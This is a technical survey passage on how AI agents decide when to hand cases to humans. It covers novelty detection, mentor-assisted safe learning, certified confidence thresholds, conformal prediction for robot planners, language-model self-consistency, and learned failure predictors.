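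To illustrate the problem with features, they trained a network to recognise only cats, airplanes and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing. A network can tell cats from vehicles by fur and legs, so training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The dogs' features therefore overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Such misses are especially serious for a handoff trigger, because every answer the network can give about a dog is wrong.

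A larger experiment estimated how much of the error any detector could remove. Li and colleagues trained an additional classifier, which they called an oracle, on the features of four ImageNet-trained networks to separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. Unlike a real detector, the oracle was trained on examples of both, but it still couldn't fully separate the two on held-out pictures from the harder collections. Its AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with the features of a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data. They call this shortfall from a perfect score irreducible error, because the features contain too little information about the difference. That is slightly too strong, since their oracle could draw only a flat boundary through the feature space and a curved one might do better. But a real detector isn't trained on the examples of unfamiliar pictures that the oracle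 had.

Real detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because of features that were irrelevant to the particular kind of novelty. When Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which kind of novelty will appear can't choose them in advance.

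Output scores miss novelty when a network is confident about something new. Li and colleagues found that the networks' uncertainty on pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, was indistinguishable from their uncertainty on familiar pictures. The opposite error is a high novelty score for a familiar but ambiguous picture. This error can be useful for handoff because a network is more likely to be wrong about such a picture, so a poor novelty detector may detect failures better than its designers intended.

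Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for new inputs that resembled the examples in it. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as new but failed on hamsters, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Another remedy is to compare many models that all fit the training data and treat their disagreement as a sign of novelty. As the training data grows, these models become more alike, so they disagree less on new inputs too. In a test with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

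A novelty detector can also work without a classifier, by estimating how probable each input is under the training distribution. Suppose that familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve around 0 and new ones from a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −3 and 3 the same low probability, although only 3 is likely to be new. Ranking inputs by their probability under this model gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking them from low to high gives 0.92, but requires knowing that new inputs tend to be larger.

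Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but this runs into the same difficulty. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how common such an input is among new inputs compared with familiar ones, and the developer doesn't know what new inputs will look like. The critique is right about what existing scores measure, but no detector can estimate this probability without some assumption about the new inputs.

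CORE answers part of the critique, because it separates the strength of the outputs from other evidence that an input belongs to its predicted class. But it too uses only the classifier's own features, so it can't recover a difference between cats and dogs that the network never learned. A one-class model trained separately on the raw pictures doesn't have this limitation, but it has no labels to indicate which differences matter, so it may react more strongly to an unusual background than to an unfamiliar animal.

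### When no failures can be collected

Despite these weaknesses, novelty detection has a great advantage over methods that learn from failures, because it doesn't need examples of failure. In some jobs, a single mistake is irreversible, so nobody can collect those examples. A surgical robot, for instance, can't be allowed to make fatal cuts in order to learn to avoid them. It has to know when to stop before its first failure, and an unfamiliar situation is one of the few signals available.

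Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) formalized this argument in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, an agent receives *T* inputs one after another. For each input *x*, it either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows it the action *m*(*x*) that the mentor would take. Every action has some probability *μ* of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

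The probability of getting through all the rounds is the product of the probabilities for each round, so an agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 per round has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's product minus the agent's. They want regret to approach zero as *T* grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero, because an agent that always asks would match the mentor without ever becoming independent.

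The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to inputs it hasn't asked about. For this, Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

|*μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *m*(*x′*))| ≤ *L* ‖*x* − *x′*‖

The left side is the change in safety when the agent, facing input *x*, takes the action the mentor chose for a different input *x′*. The assumption is that this change is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two inputs. If *L* is 0.1 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, reusing the mentor's action adds at most 0.002 to the risk of catastrophe.

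#### Why similarity alone is not enough

Plaut and colleagues first proved that any agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help falls to zero. This holds even with local generalization and a perfectly safe mentor.

The proof divides the range of inputs, from 0 to 1, into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous. Which action is safe varies independently between sections, so the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others. The danger of the wrong action is greatest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges, which keeps the example consistent with the assumption.

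For example, take *L* = 1, a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent asks no questions in at least nine tenths of the sections and can only guess there, so it chooses the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of only one in 40,000, but together they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to roughly one in 77,000.

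The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were as many sections as rounds, each section would be so narrow that the wrong actions in it would do almost no harm, and the total risk would stay limited.

#### An agent that asks when an input is far from earlier ones

The negative result depends on a mentor whose behaviour can switch arbitrarily from section to section. Plaut and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the mentor follows a rule from a known class of limited complexity. One measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the rules in a class can assign every possible combination of actions. For rules such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance", the VC dimension is one, because no such rule brakes at the larger of two distances but not at the smaller. With this measure, the inputs must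 also not concentrate too heavily on particular points, but a stricter measure removes this condition.

Their algorithm then works as follows:

1. On a small random share of rounds, the agent asks the mentor whatever the input is. It reduces the weight of every candidate rule that would have chosen a different action.
2. On the other rounds, it picks a candidate rule at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes the action this rule proposes.
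3. It searches the unfamiliar inputs on which it has asked for help before, considers only those where the mentor chose the proposed action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
4. If this distance is above a threshold, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The random questions limit how often the agent chooses a different action from the mentor, and the distance check limits how dangerous any such choice can be. Plaut and colleagues proved that, with both in place and inputs of *n* dimensions, the expected regret shrinks at least as fast as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), apart from constants and a slowly growing logarithm. The number of questions grows more slowly than *T*, so the agent asks less and less often. It doesn't need to know *L* or how dangerous any action is.

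This model covers only whether the agent avoids catastrophe, and it compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. In a real job, an action also affects which situations arise next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case. Its example is a choice between two unmarked doors, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). An agent without help can only guess. Many earlier guarantees would count an agent trapped in Hell as successful, because no better action is available there. *Safe Learning* instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same point but acts separately, so an agent in Hell falls further behind a mentor in Heaven with every round.

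Combining random questions with a distance check also works in this setting. The agent's average reward per round approaches the mentor's, and the rate of questions again falls to zero. The sequel describes this result as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment that never resets.

The guarantee is much weaker in practice than it sounds. In the sequel, the limit on the number of questions grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of rounds and *n* is the number of input dimensions. Ignoring constants and other factors, this allows about 32,000 questions in a million rounds with one dimension, 534,000 with ten and 934,000 with a hundred. An agent might ask fewer, but the features of image networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues write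 that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

#### Caution without a mentor

When no human is available, the agent may have to protect itself by doing nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns zero, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. Novelty is the distance from a central point where the policy is known to work.

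They proved that an agent that always acts in its first round, however novel the input, can have an infinite expected loss if extremely distant inputs are common enough. But an agent can also lose by being cautious. Suppose every input's distance from the centre equals the number of rounds. Acting might earn 1 each time or be disastrous, and the agent can find out only by trying. A single attempt could lose about as much as the agent could hope to earn over all the rounds, but if it never tries, it may forgo all of that reward. In this case, no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per round falls to zero.

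When inputs follow a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm can learn while acting only within a trusted region around the centre, and only where its evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. Handing over has an advantage over stopping, because an agent that asks a mentor about an unfamiliar input gets an answer it can use again, while one that abstains doesn't find out whether it would have succeeded.

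### The similarity assumption and familiar failures

In the theory, an agent may often choose a different action from the mentor on inputs close to earlier ones. The theory assumes local generalization, which guarantees that these mistakes carry little risk. Plaut and colleagues proved that without some such assumption, an agent can't reliably avoid catastrophe even when the mentor's rule is simple, because a single mistake anywhere might be fatal.

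The sequel discusses an example from medicine. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk rose sharply above 3 millimetres, an agent could make a serious mistake by applying the answer for the smaller spot to the larger one. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding of the situation would treat these two spots as dissimilar. They add that the agent only has to measure distances in this encoding, not construct it.

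This reply keeps the theorem true but moves the difficulty into the distance measure. To know that 3 and 3.1 millimetres should count as far apart, a developer has to know that the risk changes between them. The advantage of novelty detection was that it didn't need such knowledge about failures. The sequel acknowledges that its algorithm needs perfect distances, and compares this to having a perfect novelty detector. Real distances can fall far short of that, as they did for the classifier trained on cats, airplanes and trucks, whose features placed dogs among the cats.

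The algorithm can catch some failures on familiar inputs that ordinary novelty detectors miss, because it measures the distance from the current input to earlier ones where the mentor chose the action the agent now proposes. Suppose a delivery robot approaches a crossing almost identical to one where the mentor told it to stop, and the robot proposes driving on. An ordinary detector would not flag the crossing, because it closely resembles an earlier one. The algorithm searches for a similar crossing where the mentor drove on, finds none, and asks the mentor what to do.

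It does not protect against cases where the mentor's earlier answer has become wrong. The theory assumes that the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input, so it does not cover hidden changes like the reversed priority scale in the task-list experiment. Suppose an agent had learned from a mentor to give urgent tasks priority 1 before the scale was reversed. The next urgent task would closely match the stored example and have the same proposed action, so the agent would file it as the least important without asking.

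## Selective prediction with a confidence threshold

Selective prediction hands a case to a human when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold, however familiar the input is. Developers set the threshold using labelled cases, where they already know whether the agent was right, because confidence scores usually aren't true probabilities. If they were, Chow's rule would supply the threshold.

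### Coverage, selective risk and the curve that connects them

Coverage is the share of cases the agent keeps, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. An agent that keeps 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 16 of them wrong has a coverage of 80 percent and a selective risk of 2 percent. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if confidence scores tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, usually lowers selective risk too.

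The table below lists ten invented cases in order of confidence. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the agent keeps that case and all those above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 0.92 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 0.88 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.81 | right | 60% | 17% |
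| 0.74 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.45 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. With a good confidence score, the curve stays low and rises only towards the right, because errors occur mainly in the cases the agent is less sure of. In this example, the curve jumps to 33 percent at the third case, where the agent is confident but wrong, and falls to 14 percent after four correct answers. It ends at 30 percent, the agent's error rate without any handoffs. An operator could let the agent keep seven cases if they tolerate 15 percent errors, but only two if they tolerate 10 percent.

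The area under this curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, here 0.187. A perfect ranking, with the three errors at the bottom, would give 0.065, and a random one would average 0.30. If the agent's confidence in the third case had been 0.50, the AURC would have been 0.079, so one confident error accounts for more than half of the total. AURC also falls when an agent makes fewer mistakes, so it is a fair way to compare confidence scores only for the same agent on the same cases.

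### A guarantee from labelled cases

The curve describes cases with known answers, but an operator wants a limit on the error rate in future cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes how to obtain one for a trained network. The method needs a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used in training and come from the same source as the future cases.

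The simplest way to certify an error rate below 5 percent at 95 percent confidence requires 59 accepted cases without an error. If the agent's true error rate at some threshold is 5 percent, the chance that it gets 59 accepted cases in a row right is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent, and a higher error rate makes such a run even less likely. A threshold with an error rate of 5 percent or more will therefore pass this test at most 5 percent of the time, which is what 95 percent confidence means here. A run of 58 is just too short, because its probability at a 5 percent error rate is 5.1 percent.

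Only accepted cases count towards the 59, so an agent that keeps 60 percent of its cases needs about 100 labelled ones. If the agent makes *k* errors on *m* accepted cases, the upper limit *b* on its error rate is the solution of

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(*m*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = *δ*

Here C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *m*, and *δ* is the permitted chance of a wrong certificate. The left side is the probability of *k* or fewer errors if the true error rate is *b*. With no errors, the equation simplifies to (1 − *b*)ᵐ = *δ*. One error raises the number of accepted cases needed for the 5 percent limit from 59 to 93, and a second raises it to 124.

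Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 93.5 percent of images correctly. They calibrated it on about 5,000 images and allowed a 0.1 percent chance that the true error rate would exceed the guaranteed limit. With a target error rate of 1 percent, the network kept 78.6 percent of another 5,000 images and misclassified 0.92 percent of those. With a target of 5 percent, it kept 96 percent and misclassified 4.86 percent of those.

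Certifying an agent's error rate takes far more data when the true rate is close to the target. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many accepted cases give an 80 percent chance of certifying an error rate below 10 percent. If the true rate is 5 percent, 179 cases are enough, while certifying 50 groups at once, such as 50 tools, takes 450 cases per group. If the true rate is 9 percent, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 cases. They met the same difficulty with the tool calls of a 14-billion-parameter language model. The gate accepted every call when they permitted 30 percent errors, but almost none when they permitted 10 percent.

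### Choosing among many thresholds

Developers usually try many thresholds and choose the one that keeps the most cases. Each additional threshold they try makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck. If 20 unsafe thresholds each had a 5 percent chance of passing, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64 percent. In practice, the thresholds accept many of the same cases, so the chance is smaller, but it can still be well above 5 percent.

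The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a wrong certificate by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each one has to pass at 0.25 percent instead of 5 percent, and the error-free run needed to pass grows from 59 cases to 117. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep the number of tests small with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of thresholds. With 5,000 calibration cases, the search tests 13 thresholds.

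Methods that skip such a correction can miss their target even when future cases come from the same source. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to a published rule. The rule accepts as many cases as possible while keeping the number of calibration errors plus one at or below the target share of the accepted cases. With 25 calibration cases and a target of 20 percent, the true error rate in the example is 20.8 percent, averaged over all possible draws of the calibration set.

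That excess is small, and avoiding it can require many more handoffs. Wang and colleagues' method starts from a threshold certified on separate data and searches only a limited distance beyond it. They compared it with the uncorrected rule on a set of commonsense questions, using the language model Qwen2.5-32B and a target error rate of 20 percent. Their method kept 77.5 percent of the questions, with an error rate of 7.8 percent. The uncorrected rule kept almost all of them and still met the target, with an error rate of 16 percent.

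### Confidence and feature distance under the same certificate

In the ShiftGuard experiment, the distance score ranked errors less well than confidence did. The experiment also measured how many cases each score can keep under a guarantee. Gogulapati trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and used separate sets of 1,000 images to compute class averages, fit the combined scores and calibrate the thresholds. The network misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images.

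One of the scores was entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the ten classes. The full comparison covered five scores, 21 thresholds for each, and calibration sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 images, for a total of 315 rules. Gogulapati applied the Bonferroni correction to all of them together. The table shows the results for four of the scores at a target of 5 percent.

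| Score | Error AUROC | AURC | Errors in the 5,000 most trusted images | Coverage, 250 calibration images | Coverage, 1,000 calibration images | Error rate on kept images (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.923 | 0.009 | 8 | 70.79% | 84.80% | 2.06% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 0.009 | 8 | 70.84% | 84.82% | 2.05% |
| Feature distance | 0.822 | 0.018 | 48 | none | 61.96% | 1.65% |
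| All three combined | 0.881 | 0.014 | 34 | none | 80.61% | 2.21% |

Adding distance to the two confidence measures lowered coverage by about four percentage points with 1,000 calibration images. With 250, Gogulapati could not certify any threshold. After the correction for 315 rules, a threshold must accept at least 171 images to be certified, even with no errors. A set of 250 therefore allows few errors near the top of the ranking, and the distance score placed more errors there.

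Gogulapati suggests that most images receive nearly the same high confidence, so adding a noisy distance can change their ranking and move errors towards the top. The experiment did not test this explanation. The actual error rates were far below the 5 percent target because a bound that must hold for 315 rules at once is conservative.

The results come from a single training run on one dataset. They also depend on a simple distance that ignores how features vary together, so the Mahalanobis distance might do better. ShiftGuard included no shifted data, so it doesn't show whether distance would help on unfamiliar inputs.

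### A robot that asks when several options remain

A planning agent often has to choose between several plausible next steps. Conformal prediction turns the agent's confidence scores into a set of options that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this set to decide when a robot planner called KnowNo should hand over to a person. A language model proposes four next steps, the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model assigns each option a probability. If the set contains only one option, the robot carries it out, and if it contains more, the robot asks a person to choose.

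A developer sets the cutoff for the set in three steps:

1. For each calibration scenario, subtract the probability the model gave to the correct option from 1. A high result means that the model underrated the correct option.
2. Sort the results. With 99 scenarios and a target of 85 percent, take the 85th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. In a new scenario, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

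If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 99 others, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 85 percent chance of being among the lowest 85, in which case the correct option stays in the set.

Suppose a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If the model gives the two bowls probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, both pass the cutoff and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.8 and 0.1, the robot acts without asking. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each calibration task by the model's lowest confidence in the correct option at any step, so one cutoff covers the whole task.

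Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 400 scenarios. In a kitchen test with a target of 85 percent, the robot planned correctly in 87 percent of scenarios and asked for help in 67 percent. Without help, 62 percent of its plans were correct. With GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards certain answer letters, the success rate was again 87 percent, but the planner asked for help in 86 percent of scenarios. Poor confidence scores therefore lead to more handoffs rather than more failures. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) also warns that conformal prediction can compensate for poor scores with prediction sets so large that the robot asks too often.

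However, the guarantee covers all scenarios together, including those in which a person helps, so it doesn't limit selective risk. In the kitchen test, 13 percent of plans failed and the robot acted alone in 33 percent of scenarios. If all the failures occurred when it acted alone, it was wrong in 39 percent of those cases. The model may also have low confidence in the only remaining option. With a cutoff of 0.3 and probabilities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, only the first option would remain, and the robot would act on it.

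KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the robot can carry out its plans. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second assumption by certifying the outcome of whole tasks. The robot asks an expert for an action when a separately trained predictor estimates that the robot's own action would be far from the expert's.

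Handing over one step changes the situations that follow, so a developer can't work out the effect of a new threshold from old recordings. Liu and colleagues therefore rerun every calibration task at each candidate threshold and count the failures. They apply the same binomial test and Bonferroni correction as in image classification. Across three robot models and four groups of simulated tasks, average success rose by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over a version that never asked for help, and the robots met the target in most settings.

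### Confidence in language models

Language models write their answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each. These probabilities provide a confidence score with little extra computation, but they measure confidence in a particular wording. If a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "the city of Paris", each gets a lower probability, although both are the same answer. Longer answers also tend to have lower total probabilities, because each additional token multiplies the total by a number below one.

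A developer can measure a model's confidence in an answer by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and using the share of samples that agree as the score. Semantic entropy, a related score, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ *p* log₂ *p* over the groups, where *p* is each group's share of the samples. It is zero when all samples have the same meaning. Both scores are based on the answers the model gives, unlike the confidence it states in words.

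*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. The small model Qwen 0.5B answered D with a token entropy of zero, which suggests complete certainty. But five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits out of a possible 2 for four options. A model certain of D could not produce such varied samples, so the sampling must have involved more randomness than the token probabilities reflect. Agreement between samples therefore depends on how a developer draws them, and a threshold calibrated at one level of randomness may not suit another.

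Agreement among sampled answers can still catch errors that signals requiring less computation miss. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of Apple's on-device language model, found that the model's confident errors looked like correct answers. A classifier that used only features visible to users told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.55. Agreement among five sampled answers beat the best lower-compute signal by 0.19 on factual questions and 0.11 on mathematical reasoning, but it requires the model to answer every question several times.

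Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which changes what their confidence scores mean. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests two sizes of the language model Qwen3, comparing each with its reasoning switched on and off. It uses five sets of questions, with eight samples per question.

With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, but their wrong answers matched more often. For the smaller model on a standard set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched rose from 38 to 51 percent, and this chance rose in all ten combinations of model and question set. Agreement was still a good confidence score overall, and its AUROC for the smaller model fell only from 0.95 to 0.92 on mathematics and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four sets.

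Token probability was less stable. Althoubi fitted a combined score from six signals. For the smaller model, the weight on the probability of the answer tokens was positive with reasoning off and negative with reasoning on. Althoubi concludes that with reasoning on, high confidence in these tokens predicts an error, perhaps because the answer is already fixed by the time the model writes them. But this weight also depends on the other five signals, so token probability alone might still be higher for correct answers. A developer who switches reasoning on should still recalibrate the threshold.

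### Errors that every sample repeats

An error that a model repeats in every sample passes any threshold on agreement between samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) isolated such errors by drawing 15 samples for each question that a model got wrong, and called an error self-consistent if all the samples had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. When Llama 3.1 8B answered science questions, semantic entropy separated its other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.88. For self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.46, worse than guessing. These errors looked slightly more certain than the correct answers because their samples by definition don't vary in meaning, while samples of a correct answer sometimes do.

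Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or even slightly more. As models improve, a higher proportion of their errors may therefore be ones that agreement can't detect. A second model can help, because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues trained an error predictor on the internal states of a second model as well as the first, it detected more self-consistent errors in every test.

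Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how this affects a confidence threshold. In the main study, 53 participants from a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family (2025). The table shows the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, when the model keeps only questions on which at least 80 percent of its samples agree.

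| Model | Error rate on all questions | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

Handing over almost a quarter of the questions reduced GPT-4.1's error rate by only four percentage points. The larger model gave consistent answers more often than the smaller one but was no more accurate. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but a smaller rerun with fixed versions and a single prompt gave the same pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 showed similar overconfidence in a further check.

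In the same check, GPT and Claude models from the two smaller tiers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. A group of models may therefore agree because they share a misconception, which limits how much a second model can help.

A certificate stays valid despite confident errors. If the calibration cases contain enough of them, the error limit rises and the developer has to choose a stricter threshold or give up on the target. But a stricter threshold removes errors only if they have lower confidence than the correct answers. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28 percent of the questions for every participant who tried them.

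### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. If an agent moves to harder work, it may make more errors at the same level of confidence. *SCOPE* (2026) tested this with language models that judge which of two answers is better. With a threshold calibrated on an easy set of comparisons and a target error rate of 10 percent, the error rate on harder sets reached 20 percent. Calibrating on the harder sets and testing on the easy one gave error rates of 3.5 to 6.7 percent, but it also meant handing over more cases than necessary.

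A margin below the limit can absorb some of the difference between datasets. *CARE* (2026), which studies omissions in medical summaries, applied thresholds set on one dataset to another in 20 combinations. The measured rate stayed within the 15 percent limit in 19 and reached 15.5 percent in the other. On their original datasets, the thresholds had kept the rate well below the limit, which left room for a moderate shift. But the guarantee no longer applied after the move, and nobody can know in advance whether the margin will be large enough.

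Changing the model causes similar problems. Althoubi fitted a combined confidence score on one family of language models and applied it to another. The score still ranked answers well in most cases, but its probabilities could be badly wrong. For a score moved from Google's Gemma 3 to Olmo 3, the average gap between predicted and observed accuracy was 34 percentage points, compared with 10 for a score fitted on Olmo 3. A threshold set on the first family would therefore hand over the wrong number of cases on the second, even if the score ranked them correctly.

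Developers can sometimes repair a certificate if they know what has changed. Priye and colleagues tested a system that sorts users' requests by purpose, with a target error rate of at most 10 percent. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30 percent of the total, its error rate on the requests it kept reached 24.7 percent. Reweighting the calibration cases to match the new mixture cut the error rate to 6.5 percent, but the system then kept only 45.5 percent of requests. This correction also required the exact shares of the new mixture. With estimated shares, the system kept more requests and made more errors.

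New weights don't help if the inputs stay the same and the correct answers change, as happened with the reversed priority scale. In Priye and colleagues' simulation of a mild change like this, recalibrating with fresh labels restored the target but roughly halved coverage. After a change twice as large, the recalibrated system handed over everything. Monitoring was too slow to prevent the damage. With 2,000 checks, it detected a change half as large as the mild one only 11.3 percent of the time, and the system had already acted on the cases in between.

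## Failure predictors trained on past outcomes

A confidence threshold can't catch an error when the agent's scores look the same as for a correct answer. A failure predictor can draw on other evidence, because developers train it on the outcomes of earlier cases. The recipe has three steps:

1. Run the agent on many cases without handoffs.
2. Label each case a success or a failure, for instance by comparing the answer with a known one or by running software tests.
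3. Train a second model to predict this label from information that will be available when the agent has to decide.

The predictor may use the agent's input, the agent's activations (the numbers its network computes on the way to an answer) or a partial trajectory (the record of the agent's steps so far). The predictor's output is an estimate of *p* in the cost rule, but it needs calibration like any other score.

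### Predicting a classifier's errors

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, applied this method to image classifiers. A classifier's confidence in its top class tends to be high even when the answer is wrong, because it is the largest of the probabilities. They proposed using the probability of the true class instead. If a classifier shown a dog gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.3, its confidence is 0.6 but its true-class probability is 0.3.

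If the true-class probability is above 1/2, the answer is right, because no other class can have a higher probability. If it is below 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes, the answer is wrong, because some other class must be above 1/*K*. Between these two values, the answer can be right or wrong.

A deployed system doesn't know the true class, so Corbière and colleagues trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the probability the classifier gives to that class, using the classifier's features. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimate and the actual probability on labelled images. The classifier stays fixed, so its answers don't change. ConfidNet detected errors better than the classifier's own confidence did in all their tests. On two datasets they also trained it on right-or-wrong labels, which worked less well. They suggest that a probability carries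 more information about each image than a right-or-wrong label, which helps when the classifier makes few errors.

### Questions from unfamiliar sources

A failure predictor trained on familiar cases may not work on unfamiliar ones. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied this problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, using a model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. They trained the model on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, and used five other collections as unfamiliar sources. The model correctly answered 81 percent of the questions in SQuAD, 40 to 48 percent in four of the other collections, and 18 percent in the fifth.

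Their failure predictor, or calibrator, was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It used only seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the question-answering model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one unfamiliar collection, which represented the unfamiliar questions a developer can foresee. They tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from a different unfamiliar collection, which represented unforeseen ones. The table shows how many questions the system could answer while keeping 80 percent accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairs of unfamiliar collections.

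| Score that decides whether to answer | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Novelty detector with the same seven features | 37.9% |
| The model's own confidence | 48.2% |
| The model's own confidence, after training it on the extra questions too | 51.8% |
| Failure predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Failure predictor trained on both sources | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

Comparing the novelty detector in the first row with the failure predictor comes closest to a controlled test of novelty against failure. Both were the same kind of model, with the same features and training questions, and differed only in their labels. The novelty detector learned whether a question came from SQuAD, while the failure predictor learned whether the answer was right. The novelty detector did worse than plain confidence because it turned away unfamiliar questions that the question-answering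 model could answer.

Novelty still helped predict errors. When the model's confidence was 0.6, its answer was right about 80 percent of the time on SQuAD and 45 percent of the time on other sources. A predictor can correct for this difference if it can tell the sources apart, and passage length helps because it differs a lot between them. Removing passage length from the predictor's inputs reduced coverage from 56.1 to 51.7 percent. When all the test questions came from one source, the predictor had almost no advantage over the model's own confidence because there was little to correct.

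### Subtracting the noise

Some of the errors in the training labels are unavoidable. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, train a model *e*(*x*) to predict the main model's error on an input and then subtract *a*(*x*), an estimate of the error that even the best possible answer would have:

*u*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) − *a*(*x*)

The result, *u*(*x*), estimates the part of the error that better training or a better model could remove. Lahlou and colleagues developed the method mainly for choosing new training data, since collecting more examples does not reduce error that comes purely from noise.

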